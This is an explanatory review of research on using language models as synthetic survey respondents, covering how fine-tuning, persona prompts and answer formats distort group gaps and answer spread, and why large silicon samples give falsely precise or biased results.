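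Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg tested the mechanism in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), using abstract art and inkblots, which have no established meaning. Some people described what they saw, and others predicted what members of a group would see. GPT-4o mini and an 11-billion-parameter Llama did both tasks, first answering as a group member and then predicting a group's answers. Software then classified each answer as belonging to one of two groups, based only on its words. Chance accuracy was 50%.

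| Republicans or Democrats, correctly identified | Own descriptions | Predictions about the group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 64% | 79% |

GPT-4o mini also did the sorting for these figures, which may have made predictions based on its own stereotypes easier to sort. When Llama did the sorting, all three figures for predictions were lower, but people's predictions were still the hardest to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues concluded that people exaggerate real differences, whereas models produce differences that don't exist, and that this pattern remained even after they fine-tuned the models on participants' answers. The contrast is weaker for politics than for some other groups they tested, because Republicans' and Democrats' own descriptions could not be told apart, so people weren't exaggerating a detectable real difference either.

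The heuristic also cannot explain every error that models make. If higher answers are consistently more typical of one group, people can exaggerate the gap under this theory but never shrink or reverse it. Models sometimes exaggerate gaps, but those that Eriksson and colleagues tested shrank the differences between societies, and some that Li and colleagues tested reversed the age gap in loneliness. Human stereotypes do not always exaggerate either. Bordalo and colleagues cite many studies in which people's beliefs about race and gender were roughly accurate, and others in which people underestimated real differences. A model trained on many statements that old people are lonely could reverse the real difference just by repeating them.

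## How do fine-tuning, persona prompts and answer formats change the error?

Fine-tuning, the content of a persona prompt and the answer format can each make the errors larger or smaller. Some of these choices change the gap between groups, while others change only how much the answers vary.

### Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions

Developers call the first stage of this fine-tuning, on example responses, supervised instruction tuning. In the second, preference training, they reward the responses that people prefer, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The best trade-off gives each response

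new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β is the strength of the penalty. If people prefer responses that sound familiar, the reward is higher for responses that were already likely. In the simplest case, training then raises every probability to some power c greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The effect is like always giving a group's most common answer, but milder. With c = 3, correct estimates of 60% support in one group and 40% in another become 77% and 23%, while correct estimates of 20% and 8% become 1.5% and 0.1%. Preference training could therefore exaggerate some gaps and shrink others without teaching the model anything false about either group.

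*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested Tulu 3 to find the stage of training at which a model's answers lose variety. Tulu 3 is an assistant built from Llama 3.1 70B, and its developers published the model after each stage of training. The models answered six World Values Survey questions as respondents from 12 countries. The table gives the spread of their answers within countries as a percentage of the spread of human answers. The Western countries are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

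| Stage | Spread, all countries | Western countries | Other countries | Exact answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 122% | 121% | 122% | 50.3% |
| After supervised instruction tuning | 59% | 81% | 43% | 51.2% |
| After preference training | 64% | 86% | 49% | 49.7% |
| Final assistant | 60% | 83% | 45% | 50.6% |

Half of the spread disappeared in the supervised stage, before preference training began, and accuracy hardly improved. The loss of spread was much greater outside the West. Ziaei recorded only each model's most likely answer, which stays the same when all probabilities are raised to the same power, so this test could not have detected the effect of preference training described above. The base model also received a differently formatted prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

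*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting human behaviour, instead compared whole distributions of answers, measuring error on a scale from 0 to 1. As human answers went from unanimous to evenly divided, the error of base models fell by about 0.25, while that of instruction-tuned models rose by about 0.10.

However, a base model's answers may vary realistically but have little to do with the group in the prompt, so they can still miss the differences between groups. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, gave the base model Llama 2 7B descriptions of groups with different levels of education. Human groups with similar education gave similar answers, but the model's predictions did not follow this pattern.

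### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Suh and colleagues then trained four base models to predict how 22 American groups had answered 3,229 Pew questions. The training loss, like the cross-entropy used in pretraining, is smallest when the model's probabilities match the shares of the group that chose each option.

Suh and colleagues measured error as how far probability must move along the answer scale to turn the model's distribution into the human one. On Pew questions about new topics, fine-tuning lowered Llama 3 70B's error from 0.138 to 0.094. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.178, and random samples of real respondents scored 0.031. Across the models, the researchers reported reductions of 32% to 46% on new topics and 39% to 42% on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

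Fine-tuning also reduced error for groups outside the training data. For Llama 2 7B, it removed about 43% of the avoidable error for these groups, compared with about 47% for groups in the training data. After fine-tuning, the model also used the group label, and its predictions for six education groups differed in roughly the way people's answers do, although the training data covered only two of the six. This is good evidence that fine-tuning improves the pattern of group differences, but the published distances do not show whether the predicted gaps between groups are the right size.

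*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (November 2026), a preregistered test, found a similar limit. Without fine-tuning, the model predicted which questions would separate groups, and in which direction, for three of the four group comparisons. Fine-tuning on an earlier round of the survey helped it predict which questions people would disagree about most, but the model still underestimated how much they disagreed.

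Fine-tuning can also make flattening worse when the goal is to predict individuals' answers. When Ziaei trained Tulu 3 on individual answers to other World Values Survey questions, accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread of its answers fell from 64% to 50% of the human spread, and to 11% in Nigeria. Ziaei calculated that even ideal guesses from these profiles would keep only about 31% of the spread on average. In Nigeria, the model fell below that level and lost variety that the profiles could have supported.

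On one question, the fine-tuned model also erased the differences between countries. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, it answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. The respondents' own answers averaged 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. GPT-4o, which had no survey fine-tuning, gave equally uniform answers, so the socially acceptable answer probably came from training as an assistant.

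Ziaei also tried rewarding a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for each answer according to the share of people in that country who gave it. This sounds like a way to restore variety, but it has the opposite effect. If a share p of people say yes and the model says yes with probability q, its average reward is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When p is above one half, the reward rises until q reaches 1, so the model does best by always saying yes. The model's spread fell from 73% to 21% of the human spread. The training target therefore matters as much as the survey data.

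### Party labels

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three instruction-tuned models short profiles of people, including their party. The models answered American surveys as those people, on subjects including climate policy, abortion and government spending. Across the seven combinations of model and survey, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the human gap, and the spread of answers within parties was 41% to 91% of the human spread.

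These figures are direct evidence of exaggeration, which studies based on η² alone cannot provide. Both errors were largest for GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable model compared. Capability is not the only possible cause, because GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent with the party line.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested how labels in persona prompts affect models' answers when people's opinions change. They used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters read balanced briefings and discussed policy. Before and after the event, participants rated five statements about "those people", meaning the opposing party. Models rated the same statements as personas with each participant's party and 12 other traits, both with and without the briefings.

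In the published result, people's hostility fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It fell five to seven times as much (1.04 to 1.42 points) among personas played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. It barely changed among DeepSeek V3's personas and rose by 0.50 points among GPT-5.1's.

The size of the overshoot is doubtful because one of the five statements, that the other side has good reasons for its views, was charitable. More agreement with it should lower the hostility score, but in the published averages it raises the score. Reversing that item changes the human figure to −0.62 and Gemini's to −1.31, so Gemini overshot by a factor of about two instead of 6.5. GPT-5.1 still moved the wrong way, by +0.53. The paper does not give the answers to each statement needed to correct the figures for Claude and Llama.

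Wali and Tayyab isolated the effect of the party label by swapping the party in Gemini's personas and keeping the other traits the same. The figures use the original averages.

| Other traits from | Labelled Democrat | Labelled Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Real Democrats | −1.49 | −1.87 |
| Real Republicans | −1.72 | −1.59 |

The Republican label made the change larger for personas based on Democrats and slightly smaller for those based on Republicans, though the latter difference could be chance. Because the label's effect is not fixed and all four changes are large, the label cannot be the main cause of the overshoot. Removing the party altogether reduced Gemini's overshoot only from 6.5 to 4.3 times the published human change.

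Two other tests suggest that the prompt itself caused some of the change. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefings with articles about subjects such as pasta or chess, both Gemini and GPT-5.1 still became 0.75 points less hostile. More than half of Gemini's apparent change therefore required no political argument. When the question named the opposing party instead of saying "those people", Gemini's change shrank to −0.34. The original wording may not have made clear whom it meant. The human participants also heard experts and talked to one another, so the comparison with them isn't exact.

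But other evidence suggests that personas overreact to information. Bang and colleagues used personas to simulate an experiment in which people read news framed around a topic such as crime or health care. The news moved the real participants' opinions on that topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. It moved the opinions of personas with standard profiles by 0.64 in Qwen and 0.45 in Gemma.

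### One answer or several probabilities

In many early studies, researchers showed a model a multiple-choice question and read off the probability it gave to each letter. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner showed in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) that these probabilities often had little to do with the question. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey. All the models were biased towards or against the letter A, and small models often chose the same letter almost regardless of what it stood for.

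The researchers then averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options, which cancels this bias. The averaged answers gave every option close to equal probability, particularly in base models. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still more evenly divided than people's.

A model that splits its answers evenly can seem to represent one group better than another. Suppose 55% of one group and 80% of another say yes, and a model without a persona gives yes and no 50% each. The model is 5 points from the first group and 30 from the second, even if it has learned nothing about either. In several surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were closest to an even split. Some early claims about whose opinions models share may therefore reflect little more than how evenly each group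 was divided. Newer models answer more meaningfully, but Shor and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that the order of options or of the information in a profile can still change their estimates.

Asking a model for the probability of each option avoids giving every member of a group that group's most common answer. In one of Ziaei's tests, GPT-4o stated a distribution for the question about wife-beating, and answers drawn from it were varied again. Exact accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, which is natural when the model no longer always gives the most common answer. But more realistic variation within groups does not guarantee a more accurate difference between them, and Chen and colleagues' stereotyping index stayed positive with either format.

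Raising the temperature does even less. In Ziaei's fine-tuned Tulu model, raising it from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of answers and increased the spread from 50% to 51% of the human figure. A temperature of 1 uses the model's own probabilities as they are, so it cannot undo the effect of training that has already concentrated them. Higher temperatures could, but they add randomness to every answer. If a persona answers at random with probability ε and normally otherwise, then

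new gap = (1 − ε) × old gap

Randomness shrinks accurate and exaggerated gaps between groups by the same proportion. It might bring an exaggerated gap closer to the human one, but only by chance.

Personas can also give a realistic spread of answers while being individually unstable. Bang and colleagues asked each persona the same questions twice and compared how often its answers changed with how often people's answers changed between surveys ten days apart. People switched sides on 8.1% of questions. Qwen personas switched on 15% to 18% when variety was added, for example through a higher temperature, an instruction to avoid party stereotypes, or a short life story. Most of the extra variety came from individual personas answering inconsistently rather than from differences between personas.

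A prompt can also include the survey's overall result. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, this made Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for groups as accurate as interviews with 163 group members, up from 27 without it. Most of the improvement came from cancelling an error that the groups' estimates shared. This correction made the estimated level for each group much more accurate but did not change the estimated gaps between groups.

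### Invented life stories

A longer description might give a model more information than a label. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had base models invent life stories by answering open-ended interview questions. A second model rejected answers that contradicted the story so far or contained irrelevant text such as computer code. The researchers matched the stories to real survey respondents by traits including party, and had base models continue each story by answering the survey.

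One survey asked Democrats and Republicans how moral, intelligent, hard-working and open-minded each party's members were. People rate their own party much more favourably than the other party does, and the table shows by how much. Each cell gives the results for Democrats and Republicans, in that order. Because d = G/s, the spread s is the published gap G divided by d.

| Answers | Gap | Spread |
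|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 and 1.61 | 0.74 and 0.71 |
| Mistral Small, list of traits | 0.05 and 0.12 | 1.02 and 0.85 |
| Mistral Small, long life story | 1.02 and 1.07 | 1.02 and 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, life story with expert analysis | 1.26 and 1.49 | 0.35 and 0.40 |

When the prompt listed a persona's traits, party had almost no effect on the base model's answers. Prompts with long life stories restored about two thirds of the gap and left the spread of answers unchanged. GPT-4o, which is instruction-tuned, came closer to the right gap but had only about half of the human spread. Its d, the gap divided by the spread, was therefore 3.6 to 3.8, compared with about 2.2 among people, even though it slightly understated the hostility between the parties.

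Life stories also helped when a list of traits produced too large a gap. In another survey, Kang and colleagues examined how far people overestimate the other party's prejudice. The human figure for one party was 1.18, while Qwen2 72B gave 4.45 with a list of traits and 2.72 with long stories. The stories' length and consistency both mattered. For Mistral Small, removing inconsistent stories reduced the distance from human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

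These results are for base models. When Bang and colleagues tried invented life stories on instruction-tuned models, the main effect on Qwen was less stable answers. The method also relies on plausible details about imaginary people, so if the model's stories contain a false belief about a group, the method can't correct it.

### Real people's earlier answers

Digital twins avoid that problem by using information from real people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from Americans' answers to over 500 questions, mainly on personality, thinking skills and economic choices. They ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes. The main model was GPT-4.1.

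| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and random answers scored 0.629. The earlier answers hardly reduced the average error, but they made the model somewhat better at predicting which people would answer higher than others. Changing the model or the temperature raised the correlation to at most 0.23.

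The paper describes five distortions in the twins' answers. First, the answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Second, they were stereotyped, as they were closer to the answers of personas with only demographic traits than to the real people's. Third, they were less accurate for some groups, including people with less education or income. Fourth, they leaned towards trusting both people and technology. Fifth, they were too rational and well informed.

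The twins' closeness to demographic personas is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it seems. Suppose people with the same traits answer 2 or 4 equally often, and their earlier answers don't predict which. The best guess for each person is then 3, with or without those earlier answers. The twin and the demographic persona would both answer 3, one point away from every real person, without misrepresenting the group. Their closeness does show that the extra information changed the twins' answers little.

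Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated people more accurately by giving the model two-hour interviews and survey answers instead of demographic traits alone. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated 1,052 Americans. With only demographic traits, it matched 60.4% of their answers to the General Social Survey, about the same as always giving the most common answer. With interviews and survey answers, it matched 72.8%. People who were asked the same questions twice matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

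The extra information also reduced the political distortion. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among people, and the spread of answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. These figures give a rough estimate of the exaggeration in scale points, because

change in attitude per step of ideology = correlation × spread of attitudes / spread of ideology

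When the model had only demographic traits, attitudes in its answers changed with ideology about 1.5 times as much as they do among people. With the fuller information, they changed 1.3 times as much. These estimates assume that the spread of ideology stays the same, and they are approximate because they use averages over many questions.

The two studies used different models and gave them information that differed in how closely it related to the questions. In Park and colleagues' study, the model was given people's answers to other questions from the same survey, and the interviews provided a basis for answering about half of the scored questions. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, where personality test results may be of little help. Park and colleagues also found no improvement in economic games, where the interviews were less informative. A longer prompt probably helps only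 if the added information is relevant to the question.

Fine-tuning also works better when the model is given more than demographic traits. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the target questions. It reached 62.2% accuracy when given demographic traits alone and 75.2% when given interviews and survey answers.

### Stable differences within each party

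Bang and colleagues tried to add realistic variety to personas without interviews, which researchers don't always have. They randomly assigned each persona a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values such as tradition and personal success, and departures from its party's line. For instance, a Democrat might be more conservative than most Democrats on climate policy. Personas with less interest in politics depart from the party line more often, as research suggests real voters do. They also made each persona's answers more consistent and adjusted the answers to match real survey results within each party.

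Bang and colleagues judged the method by how closely correlations between the model's answers to different questions matched those between people's answers. At 90% of human consistency, Qwen's error on their main survey was 1.65 with the method and 2.15 with the best alternative, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people. Replacing the political details in the prompts with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error to 2.10, so the benefit did not come from longer prompts. But on GPT-6.1 Sol, a simple instruction to avoid party stereotypes did better than the method.

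The method removes the excess party gap only because it adjusts to real results, which would also work for ordinary personas. The random details add stable disagreement within each party, which the adjustment cannot do. They also reduced Qwen's overreaction to news framing from 0.64 standard deviations to between 0.39 and 0.48, still several times the human effect.

### Which changes alter the gap?

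| Change | Effect on the group gap | Effect on the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Not measured directly for parties; can erase differences between countries | Falls sharply |
| Fine-tuning on groups' distributions | Follows real differences better | Probably improves, but remains too small |
| Fine-tuning on single answers | Can erase it | Usually falls further |
| Stated probabilities | No consistent correction | Can recover |
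| Higher temperature | Shrinks if answers become more random | Rises mainly through noise |
| Real overall result in the prompt | Mostly unchanged | Not measured |
| Long invented life stories, base models | Moves towards the human gap | Little change |
| Relevant interviews and earlier answers | Less exaggerated | Rises |
| Random political details, adjusted to party results | Correct by construction | More stable variety |

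Using human data about the groups or the individuals is the most reliable way to make a model's gaps between groups more accurate. Long life stories are the main exception, but the evidence for them comes from base models and from questions about how partisans see each other. The effect of instruction tuning on party gaps remains the largest unknown. Base models with short profiles often understate these gaps and instruction-tuned models often exaggerate them, but the studies used different models and questions. A direct test would be to give a model such as Tulu 3 the same party questions after each stage of its training.

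## What goes wrong when model answers replace survey answers?

Synthetic respondents are fast and cheap, and they appeared accurate in early tests. Most of those tests measured whether a model reproduces the broad pattern of people's answers. Researchers who use the answers as data need more than the broad pattern, because they compare groups, estimate how strongly one variable depends on another, and judge whether a difference could be due to chance.

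### The case for synthetic respondents

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) make the best-known argument for silicon samples in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote short first-person descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Studies, giving traits such as party, ideology, race and church attendance. GPT-3, a base model, then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". A probability above 50% for the Republican candidate counted as a Republican vote. The table shows how often the prediction matched the person's reported vote.

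| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents who lean to neither party | 59% | 62% | 53% |
| Black respondents | 97% | 96% | 94% |

The model could predict most votes correctly from the person's party alone, which the description included. For independents without a leaning, it did little better than chance, although Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find this group hard to predict. The high figures for Black respondents are less impressive than they look, since always predicting a Democratic vote would also have scored well.

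The silicon samples came close to the survey's overall result in each year but would have misled a researcher studying how Trump's support changed. In the survey, Trump's share of the two-party vote fell from 47.7% in 2016 to 41.2% in 2020. In GPT-3's answers it rose from 43.2% to 47.2%, even though the model matched almost nine in ten individual votes in both years. Part of the problem may be that GPT-3's training text ended in 2019 and that the 2020 descriptions left out two traits, state of residence and feelings about the flag.

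Argyle and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a person's real answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth. They used Cramér's V to measure how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated. The average was within 0.03 of the average among people, though errors in opposite directions partly cancel in this figure. The test was generous because each association paired a predicted answer with a real one that the model had usually just seen, whereas someone who replaces a survey has no real answers to give the model.

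Forecasting a future election is a harder test, because the result can't be in the model's training data. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, by Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of people, evaluates forecasts made with GPT-6 Sol five weeks before the election. Across 14 races, the forecast margins had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. The synthetic respondents mostly got the direction of demographic differences right but made them too small, and they were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

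The evidence from experiments is stronger. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered American survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans who had seen each experimental message, and used the difference between its answers in two conditions as the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. In the later published version, the correlation remained high for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply reproducing memorized results. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies.

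Language models can replace respondents more reliably in experiments than in comparisons between groups, because both conditions of an experiment contain the same kinds of people. If GPT-4 makes everyone 10 points too trusting, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts one condition's result from the other's. When the researcher compares Democrats with Republicans, the personas differ, so the error may differ too, and subtraction would not fully remove it.

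A correlation also doesn't measure whether predicted effects are the right size, since doubling every prediction would leave a correlation of 0.85 unchanged. Bickley, an economics researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the published version that the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice as large as the real ones.

When GPT-4 replaced the participants in whole experiments, its answers also showed effects that may not exist. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 154 published psychology experiments with GPT-4 and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a message persuades Republicans more than Democrats. Where the original study had found no significant effect, GPT-4's answers produced a significant one 72% of the time.

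Flattening probably explains part of that last figure. With 100 people in each condition and a spread of 1.7, a difference must reach about 0.47 points to be statistically significant. If the spread falls to 0.6, a difference of 0.17 is enough. A trivial difference could therefore be statistically significant just because the model's respondents are too alike.

### Why more synthetic respondents do not help

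In an ordinary survey, a larger sample brings the estimate closer to the truth. This does not work for a model whose errors depend on the group. Let t₁ and t₂ be the true averages of two groups, and e₁ and e₂ the model's average errors for them. Then

model's gap = (t₂ + e₂) − (t₁ + e₁) = true gap + (e₂ − e₁)

The gap is wrong by e₂ − e₁, and the number of respondents appears nowhere in that term. It appears only in the margin of error. With n answers per group and a within-group spread of s, the 95% interval is

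model's gap ± 1.96 × s × √(2/n)

Suppose the true gap is 1.6 and the spread among people is 1.7, while the model produces a gap of 3.2 and a spread of 0.6. The table gives the interval for different sample sizes, assuming that the gap in the human sample equals the true gap.

| Answers per group | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 100 people | 1.6 ± 0.47 |
| 100 synthetic respondents | 3.2 ± 0.17 |
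| 1,000 synthetic respondents | 3.2 ± 0.05 |
| 10,000 synthetic respondents | 3.2 ± 0.02 |

With 10,000 synthetic respondents per group, the interval runs from 3.18 to 3.22, and the true gap among people lies well outside it. The calculation correctly describes how precisely the sample measures the model's own gap, but not how far that gap is from the one among people. Flattening makes the false precision worse, because with a realistic spread of answers the same sample would have given ±0.05.

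A survey of just three randomly chosen people from each group would do better here, with a typical error of about 1.4 points, while the model is off by 1.6 however often the researcher runs it. The example is extreme, but even if the model's estimate of the gap were off by only 0.3 points, about 65 people per group would be enough to give a more accurate estimate than any number of synthetic respondents.

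Large silicon samples also produce false discoveries. If two groups do not differ and a researcher surveys real people at random, a standard test gives a false positive 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. But if a model is wrong about one group's average by 0.1 points, and answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, that error becomes statistically significant at about 280 answers per group. With 10,000 per group, the test will give a false positive almost every time.

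The same thing happens in regression, the usual method for estimating how an opinion varies with age, income or party. If x is the trait and e is the model's error in the opinion, then

estimated slope = true slope + Cov(x, e) / variance of x

A synthetic respondent's answer is computed from the traits in its prompt, so its error is likely to depend on those traits too. Textbooks often treat errors in the outcome as fairly harmless because a larger sample averages away errors unrelated to x, but it does not remove errors that depend on x. For two groups coded 0 and 1, the last term is again e₂ − e₁. Controlling for other traits can change this term, but there is no reason to expect it to make the term zero.

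### Feeling thermometers

In 2023, Bisbee and colleagues ran the first detailed test of how such errors affect a political analysis. They used feeling thermometers, on which people rate their feelings towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They built a persona for each of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, using the person's demographic traits, party, ideology, interest in politics and survey year. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated 16 groups, including both parties, Muslims, Christians and immigrants, 30 times for each persona, producing more than 3.6 million ratings.

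The model's overall average ratings were all within one standard deviation of the human averages, and the model mostly put the groups in the right order, from most to least liked. However, one standard deviation is a lenient test. If people's ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 25, a model average anywhere from 25 to 75 would pass.

The errors were clearer when Bisbee and colleagues split the answers by party. Synthetic Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and synthetic Republicans were also too extreme, particularly non-Hispanic Black Republicans. The synthetic answers differed from real ones by 10 to 20 points. Exaggerated warmth in one party and exaggerated coldness in the other partly cancelled out in the overall averages, so checking only those averages would have missed a large error in the gap between the parties.

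The ratings also varied too little, especially for racial and religious groups. This matters to anyone who uses synthetic answers to decide how many people to survey. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether partisan hostility has grown since 2012, when people rated their own party 47.4 points warmer than the other. For a 99% chance of detecting growth of δ points, the approximate number of people needed is

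n = 18.4 × s² / δ²

In the later surveys the growth was 7.8 points with a spread of 31.4, so a study would need about 300 people to detect it. In the model's answers the growth was 12.5 points with a spread of 16.1, and Bisbee and colleagues calculated that 33 people would be enough. A researcher who relied on that number and interviewed 33 real partisans would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the growth. The model's exaggerated growth alone would lower the required sample to about 116 people, and its narrower spread alone would lower it to 78.

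Bisbee and colleagues then ran 22 regressions, one for each year and each of 11 rated groups, first on people's answers and then on the model's. Each coefficient shows how ratings vary with one trait when the others are held constant. Between the two sources, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly, and 32% of those, or about 15% of all coefficients, had the opposite sign. Samples this large make even unimportant differences significant, so 48% probably overstates how often a researcher would be misled. The reversed signs are harder to dismiss, although some may involve traits that are barely related to people's ratings.

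The model reproduced the effect of ideology best, with coefficients close to the human ones. It exaggerated the effect of party, and its results for other traits were much worse. A comparison of prompts shows why, since ratings were about as accurate when the persona contained only political traits as when it contained the full description. Age, race, gender, marital status, education and income therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. A researcher using the ratings to study how feelings vary with income would have been analysing little more than the model's guesses about income.

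The same prompt also gave different results over time. Bisbee and colleagues ran a simpler version of the prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model on June 25. The June ratings were slightly less extreme than the April ones, though the difference could have been chance. In July, the coldest ratings were clearly warmer and the warmest were cooler. Someone comparing the July silicon sample with an earlier one might have mistaken the change in software for a fall in partisan hostility.

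*Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) shows that output formatting can cause errors that affect some groups more than others. The model returned its ratings as a table. When it left out the header row, the researchers' code read the first rating, which was of the Democratic Party, as the header and dropped it. In June this happened often with Democratic and independent personas but rarely with Republican ones. The remaining ratings of the Democratic Party therefore over-represented Republican personas, and the researchers excluded those ratings from their analysis of the June data.

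The 2023 results may be a poor guide to today's models. But they come from a favourable setting, with a famous American survey, questions it repeats every four years and personas that included party. When Bisbee and colleagues tried other questions, surveys and countries, the results were often worse.

### Answers that repeat can still be wrong

Repeating a synthetic survey can show that the method gives the same result each time (reliability) without showing that the result is true of the people it is supposed to describe (validity). A researcher could therefore trust a result that is consistent but wrong.

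*Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research centre's blog, summarises a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr measured both. They repeated a 123-variable survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with people recruited through the opt-in platform Prolific and with 21 synthetic data sets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The table shows how often, on average, results passed a test of consistency between waves.

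| Source of answers | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, all respondents from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Synthetic, respondents built one after another | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, varied personas first, then a larger sample | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The best procedure made synthetic samples as repeatable as human ones. But average agreement with people's answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the better procedures improved agreement much less than they improved repeatability. Relationships between variables, which most research is about, were among the less repeatable results.

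Repeating a study shows how much the result varies from run to run, but it doesn't reveal the error in the gap, e₂ − e₁, because that error is the same in each run. A model that always gives a gap of 3.2 when the true gap is 1.6 is perfectly reliable, even though it doubles the gap. Agreement between repeated surveys of people is somewhat better evidence of accuracy, because each wave can recruit different people, but it doesn't rule out errors that all the waves share.

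According to NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a set of guidelines for market researchers, prompting a model with varied personas can add variety to a silicon sample, but someone has chosen that variety, so it leaves out the unexpected differences that would appear among people. A company looking for an unknown type of customer would mainly find the types it had written into its prompts.

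### How the analyst's choices change the result

Before running a synthetic survey, a researcher must choose a model, a temperature, a set of traits and a prompt format. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tested how these choices affect the results. The human data came from 85 people who had rated their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans and said how strongly they believed that people get what they deserve. Cummins generated matching samples using 252 combinations of settings, almost all of which were easy to defend.

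Among people, the two measures had a correlation of 0.26. Across the usable combinations, the correlation ranged from −0.26 to 0.71. The average, 0.21, was close to the human figure, but a researcher normally runs one combination. The closest match, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 with a full demographic profile, separate prompts for each question and a temperature of 1. With only the temperature changed, the results were:

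| Temperature | Correlation between the two measures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

With 85 respondents, chance moves a correlation by about 0.1 in either direction, so some of these differences are probably noise, but the full range is too wide for noise to be the main cause. A researcher who expected a positive relationship, a negative one or none could have found settings to support that expectation, perhaps without noticing that they were being selective.

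Cummins then repeated Argyle and colleagues' comparison of associations between survey questions. In the original silicon sample, the strengths of these associations correlated at 0.72 with those among people. Cummins used 500 of the same survey's respondents and 66 new combinations of settings, 53 of which gave usable results. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, so the original result was better than most but within the range. In the other 13 combinations, the models refused to guess some people's race, age or gender, so the choice of model can also limit what a study can find.

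The combination with the highest correlation, 0.84, ranked the associations better than the original sample did but estimated their strength less accurately. Its estimates differed from the human associations by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.05 for the original sample. GPT-4 had similarly ranked experimental effects well while estimating them at twice their actual size.

No single combination was best at everything. The combination that did best on the second test, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with a full profile, did worse than about three quarters of the others on the first. Newer models were not consistently better. Cummins expects the best settings to depend on the subject, citing Boelaert and colleagues (2025). If so, a company that shows its method works on past questions about voting has given little evidence that it will work on a new question about housing.

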